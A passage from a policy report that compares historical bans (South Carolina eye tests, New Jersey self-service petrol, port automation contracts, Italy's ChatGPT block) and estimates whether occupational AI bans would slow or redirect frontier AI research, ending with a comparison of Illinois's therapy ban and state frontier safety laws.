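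| Eye tests in South Carolina | Since 2016 | Yes, through prescriptions | Yes | Few, such as overseas websites | People renewing prescriptions | Optometrists | In force |
| AI therapy in Illinois | Since August 2025 | Advertising yes, conversations no | No | Yes, general chatbots | Makers and users of therapy apps | Therapists and the state | In force |
| Heavy driverless trucks in California | 12 years | Yes | No, but a state permit | Only in other states | Truck developers and freight customers | Teamsters | Regulator lifted it; union is suing |
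| GM crops in the EU | Since 1998 | Yes | No, but official approval | Yes, imports | Seed companies and some farmers | National governments, campaigners and much of the public | In force, with looser rules for edited plants from 2028 |

### Why Texas gave way and South Carolina did not

The required signature explains why South Carolina's ban works, but it only indirectly explains why Texas repealed its own. The Texas ban ended because legislators changed the law, not because people ignored it. However, Texans could still order the program by post, and a ban that is obviously easy to evade is harder to defend.

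A ban also doesn't need a professional's signature to work. Without one, California kept heavy driverless trucks off its roads, and the EU has kept GM crops out of nearly all its fields. Both places, like South Carolina, have a checkpoint, meaning something that officials can check and users can't avoid. A truck has to use a road, a crop has to stand in a field, and a buyer of glasses has to show a prescription.

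Broad wording probably hurt the Texas ban. The state's definition of legal practice had already been applied to a printed manual on wills, so every publisher of self-help books had a reason to want it changed. South Carolina's law covers only lenses, so companies that prescribe eye drops online could ignore it. But the EU's rules cover every GM plant and have lasted since the 1990s. A broad ban seems to be at risk mainly when it threatens products that people already use. Texans were already buying Quicken Family Lawyer, whereas European farmers had barely begun to plant GM crops when approvals stopped.

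Parsons also had allies, including a subsidiary of H&R Block, while Opternative fought largely alone. But rich backers did not save GM crops in Europe, where BASF and its competitors had far more money than Parsons. The strength of a ban's defenders seems to matter more. South Carolina's optometrists lobbied hard for their ban, but the State Bar of Texas did not fight for one that supposedly protected its members.

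The courts' standard of review helps to explain the outcome only in South Carolina, where the state supreme court applied a lenient test. In Texas, the legislature acted before an appeals court could rule on free speech. Free speech could matter more for chatbots, because a ban on advice restricts speech more plainly than a ban on prescriptions does. But Upsolve's experience in New York suggests that a free speech challenge is far from certain to succeed.

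How each ban began may matter as much as these other differences. A judge created the Texas ban by applying an older statute, so legislators could undo it without admitting a mistake. South Carolina's legislators passed theirs by overriding a veto almost unanimously. Whether a ban remains law is a separate question from whether it changes what people do. The most likely explanation is that Texas repealed its ban because neither the legislature nor the bar was committed to it, and that South Carolina's keeps software out because glasses need a prescription.

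### Petrol stations in New Jersey and Oregon

A ban can be easy to enforce and still not last, as happened with most state bans on self-service petrol. Johnson and Romeo (2000), in *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market*, report that 23 American states barred drivers from filling their own tanks in 1968. By 1992 only New Jersey and Oregon still did, even though a petrol pump is at least as easy to inspect as a truck.

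Where bans on self-service gasoline survived, they durably slowed its spread. *Customer-Employee Substitution* (Basker, Foster and Klimek, 2017) uses census records from 1977 to 1992 to compare individual stations under a state or local ban with a large group of stations elsewhere. Self-service pumps made up less than 5% of pumps at stations under a ban and 70% elsewhere. Even these few may be reporting errors or pumps at exempt stations, such as those that serve company fleets.

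Bans on self-service gasoline cost drivers little. Johnson and Romeo estimated that the bans raised stations' margins by 3 to 5 cents a gallon. The Conversation cites a later study which found that prices fell by 4.4 cents a gallon after Oregon partly lifted its ban in 2018. On a 15-gallon tank, that is 66 cents. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) gives the same estimate but adds that Oregon's prices showed no clear change, perhaps because other fluctuations hid the effect. Drivers are unlikely to campaign for repeal over a cost that even researchers have trouble detecting.

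The number of jobs at stake is less certain. The Knee Regulatory Research Center estimates that New Jersey has about 7,000 attendants. The Conversation gives 7,410, but its assumption of two attendants at each of 3,205 stations yields 6,410. Repeal would eliminate only some of these jobs. Basker and colleagues estimate that a station selling 700,000 gallons a year needs four attendants with full service and three with self-service. At that ratio, New Jersey would lose about 1,750 of the 7,000 jobs. The loss today would probably be larger, because most of the data predate card payment at the pump.

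New Jersey's ban on self-service gas began as protection for established stations. In the late 1940s Irving Reingold opened a cheaper self-service station in Hackensack. His competitors tried to intimidate him, and someone shot at the station from a passing car. When intimidation failed, they proposed the ban, which took effect in 1949. One of its stated aims was to protect small stations, but according to Johnson and Romeo it later did little for them.

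The ban has lasted even though the state's petrol dealers, who originally supported it, dropped their support when they couldn't find enough staff during the pandemic. Nearly three-quarters of residents opposed repeal in a 2022 Rutgers poll, and Governor Phil Murphy had called trying to reverse the ban "political suicide". A Monmouth poll the same year found a slight majority for self-service if stations also had to offer full service, so some people support the ban only because they don't want to lose the attendant.

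Oregon banned self-service at gas stations in 1951 and lifted the ban in stages. Legislators first allowed self-service at night in rural counties, then at all hours in the sparsely populated east, and the fire marshal suspended the ban during heat waves. In 2023 legislators allowed it statewide, by 47 votes to 10 in the House and 16 to 9 in the Senate (Selsky, 2023, *‘It’s about time’*). Station owners said they could not hire enough attendants even with paid leave and retirement benefits. A union that represented some of the workers opposed the change and predicted layoffs.

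The new law still requires stations to staff at least half their pumps and to charge the same price at staffed and self-service pumps. The Chronicle reports that the governor thought it was unclear how the law would be enforced, since it relies on drivers to report violations. New Jersey faced the same labour shortage and kept its ban. Oregon's earlier exceptions may explain the difference, because they let people see self-service at work in their own state. Two states are too few to be sure.

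### Dockworkers on two coasts

American dockworkers limit automation through contracts instead of laws, and the two coasts have opposite terms. The East and Gulf coasts handle 60% of the country's import and export containers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* (2025). The union contract there bars equipment that is "devoid of human interaction", a clause FreightWaves described when the union negotiated its 2018 contract. The settlement published by USMX (2025), the employers' alliance, keeps the 2018 terms in force until 30 September 2030 except where it modifies them. On the West Coast, a different union's contract forbids it to obstruct labour-saving devices and accepts that robotic terminals will replace workers, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*.

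The result looks like what we would expect from the contracts. CBS News reports that the only three fully automated terminals in the United States are in Los Angeles and Long Beach. But those are also the country's two largest container ports, and automated equipment pays off only with a lot of cargo. GAO (2024), the audit office of the US Congress, reports that some terminals replaced diesel trucks with automated electric vehicles to meet California's emissions targets. The port of New York and New Jersey is among the three largest and has no fully automated terminal. That is some evidence that the contract matters, but it is only one port.

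The same caution applies to comparisons with other countries. GAO found automated cargo-handling equipment at four of the ten largest American ports and at nine of ten large foreign ones. People in the industry told GAO that labour agreements were one reason for the difference. They also said the foreign ports handle more cargo and that many mostly move containers from ship to ship, which is easier to automate than loading trucks and trains.

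The East Coast union can defend its clause because it can stop trade. Its members struck for three days in October 2024 and won a 62% pay rise over six years, then settled the automation terms in January 2025, days before they were due to strike again. Nearly 99% of those voting approved the contract, according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025). Few other workers have this power. AFP's *US labor unions fight to contain AI disruption* (2025) calls the dockworkers' success exceptional and notes that Colorado's governor had just vetoed a bill against driverless trucks.

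### How the human's part can shrink

The dock contract also shows how a rule that keeps a person involved can last while the person does less. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, where cranes make part of each movement by themselves. Workers lift and place the containers by video link, and one worker can be responsible for several cranes, while a traditional terminal has at least one operator per crane. The contract allows this equipment because it is not "devoid of human interaction".

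In the 2025 contract, the union won one extra job for each semi-automated crane. Labor Notes says this is still less work than conventional cranes would need, and in New Jersey the new workers will maintain the cranes, not operate them. The Port of Virginia has 116 such cranes and plans to add 36. Some terminals have changed the gate clerk's job in a similar way. Clerks used to write down each truck's details by hand, but now sensors record them and clerks only verify the result.

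These jobs don't require an occupational licence, so they are only an approximate guide to human sign-off rules in medicine or law. But employers there have the same incentive to give approvers more to approve if they can't remove them. If a doctor who reviews six AI-written treatment plans an hour later has to review 60, the time for each falls from ten minutes to one, though a doctor still signs every plan. Companies keep most of the savings under a sign-off rule, so they have less reason to fight it than a full ban, and it may last longer. A state that wants real review should measure how long approvers spend on each case and how often they change or reject the software's work.

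### Italy's ChatGPT block

Italy's block of ChatGPT is the closest thing to a test of blocking a general-purpose model in a democracy. On 1 April 2023 the country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for everyone in Italy, citing privacy, and it lifted the block about four weeks later after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The block covered every use of one product, so it was not a sector deployment ban. But a state that wanted to stop people from getting therapy or legal advice from a general chatbot would face the same problem of keeping them off a website.

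In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) measured how Italy's block on ChatGPT affected programmers. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared how Italians' activity changed between the four working days before the block and the four after it with how activity changed in the other three countries. The block had no significant overall effect on how much code Italians produced. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code or distracting them. Experienced users resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

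The finding depends heavily on what researchers measure. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version that the 2024 paper replaces, used about 8,000 users. It found that for two working days, those affiliated with an organisation were about half as likely to release finished software. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study, found that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7%. These results differ even in the direction of the effect, so they are poor evidence that the block helped or harmed programmers.

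The evidence that people looked for ways around the block is more consistent. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries. On the first working day, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on Google's index. Over the week, the average was about 21 points higher than expected. Use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by roughly 9%. *Beyond Code* also found a rise in VPN searches, which returned to normal after the block ended.

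Nobody measured how many Italians kept using ChatGPT. Searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone installed one. Programmers could also switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that stayed available. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs on their computers. A block may therefore stop a hospital or law firm from using a chatbot at work but do much less to stop a person from asking one for advice at home.

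### Four conditions for durable slowing

The cases support four claims, each of which later evidence could prove wrong.

1. A ban keeps use low only if it has a checkpoint. If a state without one kept people's private use of chatbots for a banned purpose well below its neighbours' for five years, this would be false.
2. A checkpoint is not enough if a close substitute stays legal. European farmers grow hardly any GM soya, but European pigs eat plenty of it. A large, lasting fall in total use despite an easy legal substitute would count against this claim.
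3. A ban that costs firms or customers a lot lasts only while an organised group fights for it or the public likes it. The firemen's union kept an expensive rule alive for decades, while the Texas ban had no such defender. A costly ban that lasted ten years with neither kind of support would refute the claim.
4. A ban lasts longer if it continues until somebody acts to end it. California's weight limit stayed in force through years of argument, even though the governor vetoed two bills that would have required human operators. If bans with expiry dates turned out to last just as long as those without, this claim would be wrong.

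A required signature does less to enforce a rule when the person signing gains from breaking it. An eye doctor in South Carolina has little to gain, but a lawyer who drafts a brief with AI saves hours of work, and the signature doesn't show who or what wrote the brief. Courts mostly notice the use of AI when the citations are false.

### Therapy, law, medicine and trucking

Judging by these conditions, the bans on AI therapy will remain in force but barely reduce the use of AI for mental health. Therapists' associations support the bans, and users who lose a specialised app can turn to ChatGPT, so few people have a strong reason to demand repeal. By August 2030, the share of Illinois residents who use any chatbot for mental health support should be close to the share in Indiana. A gap of more than a fifth that began after the ban would be good evidence against this prediction. Colorado's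 ban on insurance payments for AI psychotherapy should work better, because compliance can be checked in insurers' records.

Bans on AI legal advice to the public face the same problem and have weaker support. If a state passes one as broad as New York's original bill, it will probably narrow the law or rarely enforce it against general chatbots. A ban on lawyers' use of AI would fail too, because a court can't see how a lawyer wrote a brief. Rules that make lawyers responsible for every filing should last, because courts can punish false citations without finding out which software produced them.

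Bans on AI in medicine are likely to hold for prescriptions, and probably for other decisions that need a doctor's order, but not for information and advice. A state can stop software from issuing prescriptions by itself, because pharmacists won't dispense a restricted drug without a valid prescription, but it can't easily stop someone from asking a chatbot what a rash might be. States could also choose to let software prescribe. If patients in those states got cheaper and equally safe care, the remaining bans would become harder to defend.

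A law requiring a driver in every heavy truck would be easy to enforce but might not last, because it would cost far more than New Jersey's petrol attendants. Labour is roughly 40% of the cost of trucking, whereas the attendants add 4.4 cents a gallon, or about 1.5% of the price of petrol at $3. If driverless freight becomes cheap in Texas, shippers in a state that still requires drivers will see how much they could save. Such a state would probably first exempt motorway trips between depots, much as Oregon first exempted rural petrol stations. The Teamsters could delay this for years, but the requirement is unlikely to still have no exceptions ten years after driverless freight becomes common elsewhere.

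### Which predictions are weakest

The six main cases make bans look more durable than they usually are. Four of them lasted at least ten years, but that partly reflects which bans are easy to study. Long disputes produce lawsuits, official inquiries and statistics, while bans that everyone quietly ignored, or that a legislature dropped after a few months, are less likely to have left much of a record. Of the 23 petrol bans, only two survived to 1992 and only one survives now.

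The predictions about what a ban does while it is in force are more reliable than those about how long it will last, because we can see how a prescription or permit requirement stops a product. The predictions about how long a ban will last rest on six political fights that differed in many ways, and it is easy to find a pattern in so few cases once the outcomes are known. The trucking and medical predictions are especially uncertain, because the first relies mostly on one state and the second relies mostly on eye tests, which are a small and unusual part of medicine.

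Bans on AI may also end sooner than the older cases suggest, because AI is improving quickly. The estimated cost of a ban on self-service petrol was about the same in 2018 as in the older study, so New Jersey's drivers never had a new reason to object. The cost of keeping AI out of a job could grow every year, and a ban that voters hardly notice in 2026 might be very expensive by 2030.

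## Whether occupational bans redirect capability development

California's weight limit and Europe's crop rules pushed testing elsewhere because they restricted the testing itself. A ban on AI therapy or legal advice leaves the laboratories that build general-purpose models free to train and test them anywhere. Such a ban can still affect their research by taking away customers, which reduces income and frees up computer chips. The therapy bans now in force almost certainly have a negligible effect. Even a national ban covering law, medicine and therapy would probably change a large laboratory's research spending by a few per cent at most, and it isn't clear whether spending would rise or fall.

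### Three ways development could move

A laboratory that loses therapy customers in Illinois has little reason to move its researchers to another state or country. The ban doesn't apply to their research, and the laboratory can block users in Illinois. It might move if it took the ban as a sign of stricter laws to come.

The company could instead turn to another sector, for example by training its next model to be better at accounting. This is easier for a general-purpose laboratory than for a company like Slingshot AI, which built its whole product around therapy.

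An occupational ban could also move engineers and chips from serving customers to building the next model. People who worry about advanced AI disagree mainly about this possibility, because a ban on using AI could then speed up AI development.

### The case that bans slow research

*Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, a LessWrong forum post written soon after ChatGPT's release, predicted that American officials would restrict AI to protect white-collar professionals. Its author argued that these professionals have much more contact with policymakers than truck drivers do, and that ChatGPT let them see at home how AI could replace them. The author expected the resulting rules to be badly designed for safety but still to slow both the use of AI and research on its capabilities.

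The simplest way occupational bans could redirect capability development is by lowering its expected returns. If a better model can't be sold to law firms and clinics, it will earn less, so developers and investors will spend less on building it. This effect requires that the bans cover a lot of paid work and that customers actually stop paying. The developer must also be unable to replace those customers, and its research budget must depend on what it earns.

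The prediction is harder to judge because the post's list of likely measures includes liability for the makers of models and licences to develop AI, as well as bans in certain professions and more occupational licensing. Liability and development licences apply to developers directly, so they could slow research even if developers lost no customers. If research did slow after a mixture of such laws, the occupational bans might not have contributed.

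One reader objected that AI benefits nearly everyone, that the federal government fears falling behind China, and that a serious slowdown would need new federal laws, which technology companies could block. The author replied that agencies could stretch their existing powers, as they did when they halted evictions during the pandemic. The eviction ban is a weak precedent because the Supreme Court ended it in 2021. The states' therapy bans are a better answer because they needed no federal law, but they cover under a tenth of Americans.

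The author also suggested that big technology companies might tacitly agree not to replace lawyers while doing more military research. That would change the direction of AI development without necessarily slowing it.

### The case that bans push resources into research

The opposite argument is that bans could shift resources into AI research. Many of the chips that run finished models for customers (inference) can also run experiments or train new models. If a patchwork of job-protecting laws shrinks the market for applications, companies may use these chips for research instead. Engineers who built legal or medical products could move to research too.

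This argument assumes that the company keeps its chips after losing customers, has no better-paying use for them and can still afford to run them. It also assumes that researchers have useful experiments they lack the computing power to run. The claim about people is weaker, because someone who sells software to hospitals can't easily become an AI researcher, though an engineer on the same product might.

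Both arguments depend on the assumption that the ban reduces the use of AI. Even that is doubtful in Illinois, because people there can still talk to ChatGPT about their anxiety.

### How much revenue a ban removes

A simple model shows how large the effect could be:

*L* = *R* × *s* × *g* × *d* × (1 − *m*)

- *L* is the revenue the company loses in a year, and *R* is its total revenue.
- *s* is the share of revenue that comes from the banned sector.
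- *g* is the share of that sector's revenue that comes from places with a ban.
- *d* is the share of the covered use that stops.
- *m* is the share of the resulting loss that the company makes up from other uses.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a good company to try this on because it had to publish detailed accounts before listing its shares. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it earned $17 billion in the three months to September 2026. Four such quarters give an *R* of $68 billion, ignoring further growth.

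The sector's share of AI use is harder to estimate. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations in February and matched their tasks to the occupations that normally perform them. Computing and mathematical tasks accounted for 35% of conversations on its consumer site, and management tasks for 5%. A year earlier, in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa, Tamkin and colleagues put computing and mathematics at 37.2% and arts and media at 10.3%, with physical work near the bottom. They note that a question about nutrition may come from someone on a diet, not a dietitian. That makes the data useful for assessing bans on advice to the public, which cover such questions.

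Shares of conversations are only a rough guide to shares of revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion in February 2026. The whole company's annualized revenue was then $14 billion, so Claude Code brought in about 18%. Programming's total share was higher, because programmers also pay for Claude through other products.

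The table applies the model to four bans. The 35% for programming comes from the February conversations, and the seven states' share of the American population is known. All the other percentages are assumptions, including the 50% for the United States' share of Anthropic's revenue.

| Ban | *s* | *g* | *d* | *m* | Revenue lost per year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy in seven states, little use stops | 2% | 5% | 10% | 50% | $3.4 million | 0.005% |
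| Therapy in seven states, all use stops | 2% | 5% | 100% | 0% | $68 million | 0.1% |
| Law, medicine and therapy, whole country | 10% | 50% | 50% | 25% | $1.3 billion | 1.9% |
| Programming, whole country | 35% | 50% | 80% | 10% | $8.6 billion | 12.6% |

Under the first set of assumptions, the therapy bans cost Anthropic less each year than it takes in over half an hour. If California's governor had signed the state's ban, the loss would have roughly doubled, to about $7.5 million. Even perfect enforcement in the seven states would cost Anthropic a thousandth of its revenue.

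The actual loss from a therapy ban is probably nearer the low figure. Subscribers who can no longer ask a chatbot about anxiety may keep paying for its other uses, and free users pay no subscription fee. For programming, using Claude Code's 18% instead of 35% would lower the estimated loss to $4.4 billion, or 6.5% of revenue, which is still more than three times the estimate for law, medicine and therapy combined.

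Other companies would lose revenue too. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, put the combined annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $100 billion in July. If the table's assumptions held for both companies, a national ban on AI in law, medicine and therapy would reduce that revenue by about $1.9 billion.

Current revenue may understate what these professions will be worth later. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) compared about 888,000 published instruction files for AI agents with official descriptions of job tasks. The files covered a larger share of tasks in better-paid occupations among those that need at most a bachelor's degree, but a smaller share among those that need a master's or more, and technical feasibility did not fully explain the gap. The files come mainly from technically skilled early adopters, who may know little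 about medicine or law. But if highly paid professionals catch up, licensed work could become a much bigger market. If its share rose from 10% to 25%, the loss from the national ban would rise to 4.7% of revenue.

### From lost revenue to research spending

AI laboratories have not had to pay for research out of revenue, because investors have covered the gap between revenue and spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic earned $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and development. It calls these figures somewhat speculative. OpenAI reportedly had costs of $34 billion that year against revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

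If Anthropic cut its spending on research computing by 42 cents for every dollar of lost revenue, the same proportion as in its 2025 spending, the national ban on AI in law, medicine and therapy would reduce that spending by about $540 million a year. Sacra puts the company's total spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion a year, so the cut would be 1.4% of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this total is growing fourfold each year, or by 1.4% about every four days.

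Anthropic might not cut research at all. It had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September. Epoch AI studied how the company pays for its chips and data centres and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

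Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, nearly twice the quarterly loss from the imagined national ban. Its spending on computing still rose by more than 75%. The comparison is imperfect because a company cuts prices partly to attract customers, but it seems unlikely that the loss from such a ban would force a fast-growing laboratory to cut research.

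The most plausible way for occupational bans to slow research is by lowering investors' expectations of future profits. Investors are paying for profits many years away, so a ban that convinced them AI would never be allowed to practise medicine could reduce investment by much more than the income lost this year. This would happen only if investors expected such bans to last and to spread across large countries, and the therapy laws are a long way from that.

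### When freed chips would go to training

Whether a ban speeds research or slows it depends on how much computing each lost dollar frees. Let *k* be the cost of the computing needed to serve a dollar's worth of customers, and *f* the share of the freed computing that the company moves to research. Let *r* be the amount it cuts from research for each dollar of revenue it loses. Research computing increases only if

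*kf* > *r*.

Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply a *k* of about 60 cents. In the third quarter of 2026, all of Anthropic's computing, including research, cost only 58 cents per dollar of revenue. If the company still divided its computing between customers and research as it did in 2025, *k* would now be about 23 cents. In that case, even if every chip freed by the ban went to research, the ban would speed up research only if the company cut its spending on research computing by less than 23 cents for each dollar of lost revenue.

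Free users are an exception. If they stop using a chatbot, the company saves computing power without losing a subscription, so a ban that mainly affected them could free up chips at almost no cost. Many people who ask chatbots for emotional support may be free users.

At the moment *r* is probably close to zero because investors have plenty of money, but *f* is probably close to zero too, because other customers would take most of the freed chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla's estimate that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, is growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold. A company without enough chips to serve programmers doesn't need to find a new use for the chips it had been using to answer legal questions.

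Anthropic could also give up some of its rented computing. It spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, about half its spending on computing (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company says this capacity costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year deals, so if demand fell, the obvious response would be to let the short-term contracts lapse.

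This may change. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and plans to replace short-term rentals with long-term capacity, which it can't easily hand back. If demand fell short, it would have to cut prices, rent the chips to others or give them to its researchers. Freed computing is therefore most likely to go to research during a glut, when the company has already paid for the chips and few customers want them. But a glut would probably also frighten investors, which would raise *r*.

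Little of the freed computing would go directly into training the next model. Epoch AI found that final training runs took up a minority of research computing at all three companies it compared, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes to experiments and other development work. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI computing lies outside frontier AI, so if the company that lost business was an app maker renting chips from a cloud provider, the freed chips might never reach a leading laboratory.

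The national ban would in any case free only about 1.9% of the computing that serves customers, or roughly 0.75% of Anthropic's total. Even these figures are probably too high, because legal and medical questions often call for an explanation. In a later report on work-related conversations, Anthropic (2026) found that a typical explanation used about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, while building an app used more than three times as many.

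In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose slowing AI by having laboratories shift chips from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research. In their illustrative example, the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. If a shift that large would cause only a year's delay, moving less than 1% of a laboratory's chips into capabilities research could hardly bring an intelligence explosion forward by more than days.

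### Research follows expected profit

A ban could still change what laboratories work on, even if it doesn't change their total spending. Economists use the term directed technical change for the idea that research follows expected profit. If software can't legally give medical advice, research on medical advice pays less, and research on permitted work such as programming becomes relatively more attractive.

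In 2004, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn tested whether drug development follows the market. They used changes in the age of the American population to predict demand for different types of drugs, because ageing affects demand independently of scientific progress. A 1% increase in the expected market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. In 2015, Pierre Dubois and colleagues used newer, international data and also found that a larger market led to more new drugs, but they put the increase at only 0.23%.

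Under the table's assumptions, the national ban would remove a quarter of Anthropic's worldwide revenue from law, medicine and therapy. If AI research responded as drug research does, work specific to those fields would fall by about 6% on the lower estimate and by more than half on the higher one. Some of that work makes chatbots less likely to give dangerous answers. People who evade the ban could therefore end up asking the same questions of a chatbot whose developer has less reason to improve the answers.

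AI differs from medicine in that most research on a general-purpose model serves many occupations at once. A model that reasons better will be more useful to both lawyers and programmers, for example. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes two stages of training: pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and reinforcement learning, which then teaches it to do things like solve science problems and write code. An occupational ban should barely affect pretraining but could affect reinforcement learning more, because a laboratory has to choose which tasks the model practises. The laboratory might, for instance, pay lawyers to write fewer exercises and programmers to write more.

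### Programming and AI research

A shift towards programming would matter more than a shift towards accounting, because laboratories use programming agents to build better AI. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The same September, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the rise is more informative than the exact percentage.

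Other measures also show rapid change. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. An hour of an agent's time is not necessarily worth an hour of a person's, and people still have to decide what to do with the results. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

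If human attention is the bottleneck in research, it limits how quickly extra chips can speed up the work. A laboratory might then gain more from one engineer with good judgement who moves from a cancelled medical product than from the chips that product used. This is speculation, because no ban has yet closed a product large enough to test it.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. The company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less computing than outsiders had generally estimated. He still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims are compatible because researchers need chips to find out which algorithms work. They suggest that a rule limiting AI's role in designing and testing algorithms could slow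 progress much more than a rule that took away some of a laboratory's customers.

Occupational bans are unlikely to reach software development or AI research, because states do not generally require a licence for either. A state can apply its medical practice act to a chatbot, but it has no comparable law to apply to a coding agent. It would also struggle to enforce a new one, because the work happens inside a company's own systems, with no prescription or permit to check. A ban on using AI in AI research would be a restriction on AI development, and enforcing it would require inspectors.

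The revenue model would also fail to measure the effect of such a ban. Anthropic makes no sale when it uses Claude to write its own training code, so *L* would be zero even if research slowed sharply. A laboratory is also unlikely to give up this use because it has lost customers elsewhere. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) describes using AI to improve AI as Anthropic's core business plan and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

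Banning AI from the occupations that bans usually protect is therefore a poor way to slow capability development. Such bans might still affect how suddenly AI reaches the public, because unused abilities could build up while a ban is in force, but that is separate from how fast the abilities improve.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Existing economic models of AI offer little help in predicting whether bans redirect development. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how investment in AI leads to automation and economic growth, and it divides computing between training models and running them. It leaves out occupational bans, though its documentation mentions labour market regulation as a possible extension. A researcher could represent a ban by stopping the model from automating certain tasks. But GATE also assumes a planner who chooses investment for the good of society. To find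 out how laboratories respond to a ban, the researcher would have to replace the planner with companies that seek profits and compete for customers.

The estimates would be considerably narrower if laboratories published revenue by occupation and state, separating free users from paying ones. Those figures would replace most of the assumptions in the table, and comparing states before and after a ban would show how much use stops and how much moves to other work.

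The most useful figures would show how laboratories divide their chips between serving customers, running experiments and doing final training runs. Larsen and Dean propose regular disclosures of this kind, checked by an independent auditor. If the share for research rose faster after a large ban at the laboratories that had earned the most from the banned work, that would support the claim that bans push resources into research. If those laboratories cut research while their rivals didn't, that would support the claim that bans slow research.

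The therapy bans are too small to show up in such figures. Researchers could instead study how companies respond to larger losses of revenue, such as when a national market suddenly closes or a major customer leaves. They could also follow the careers of engineers at specialised companies that withdraw from banned markets. If many of Slingshot's engineers joined leading laboratories, for example, and engineers at similar companies unaffected by a ban did not, that would be the first direct sign that a ban on using AI had contributed to its development.

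## How occupational bans affect laws on AI safety

Occupational bans do little to slow AI development, so if they change the risk from advanced AI, they probably do it through politics. They might win allies for frontier safety laws, or use up the attention and goodwill that those laws need. There is little sign of either so far. Illinois has passed both occupational bans and frontier safety laws. Recent bills in Congress mostly treat the two separately, but in a way that threatens frontier safety laws more.

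### What frontier safety laws require

Three states have frontier safety laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that all three define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

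Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk and what they do about it. The framework must also cover their internal use of models and the security of model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. From 2028, Illinois will also require annual independent audits.

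These are light requirements. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) points out that a company can comply with California's law by publishing a document that covers every required topic and says almost nothing, and gives xAI's framework as an example. In Illinois, companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. The definition of a frontier model also excludes any model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, however capable it is.

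An occupational ban covers none of this conduct. The table compares Illinois's two laws, assuming in the last three rows that the company and its model are large enough for SB 315 to apply:

| What a company does | Illinois therapy ban | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Sells an AI therapist built on a small model | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Trains a model that could help someone make a biological weapon | Not covered | Must assess the risk and publish its approach |
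| Stores model weights | Not covered | Must publish how it secures them |
| Uses an unreleased model for its own research | Not covered | Must cover internal use in its framework |

A laboratory could therefore obey the therapy ban and still have its most dangerous model stolen. Frontier safety laws do little to protect people who use chatbots as therapists, because even a series of suicides would not normally count as a single incident with more than 50 victims.

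### Whether a ban buys useful time

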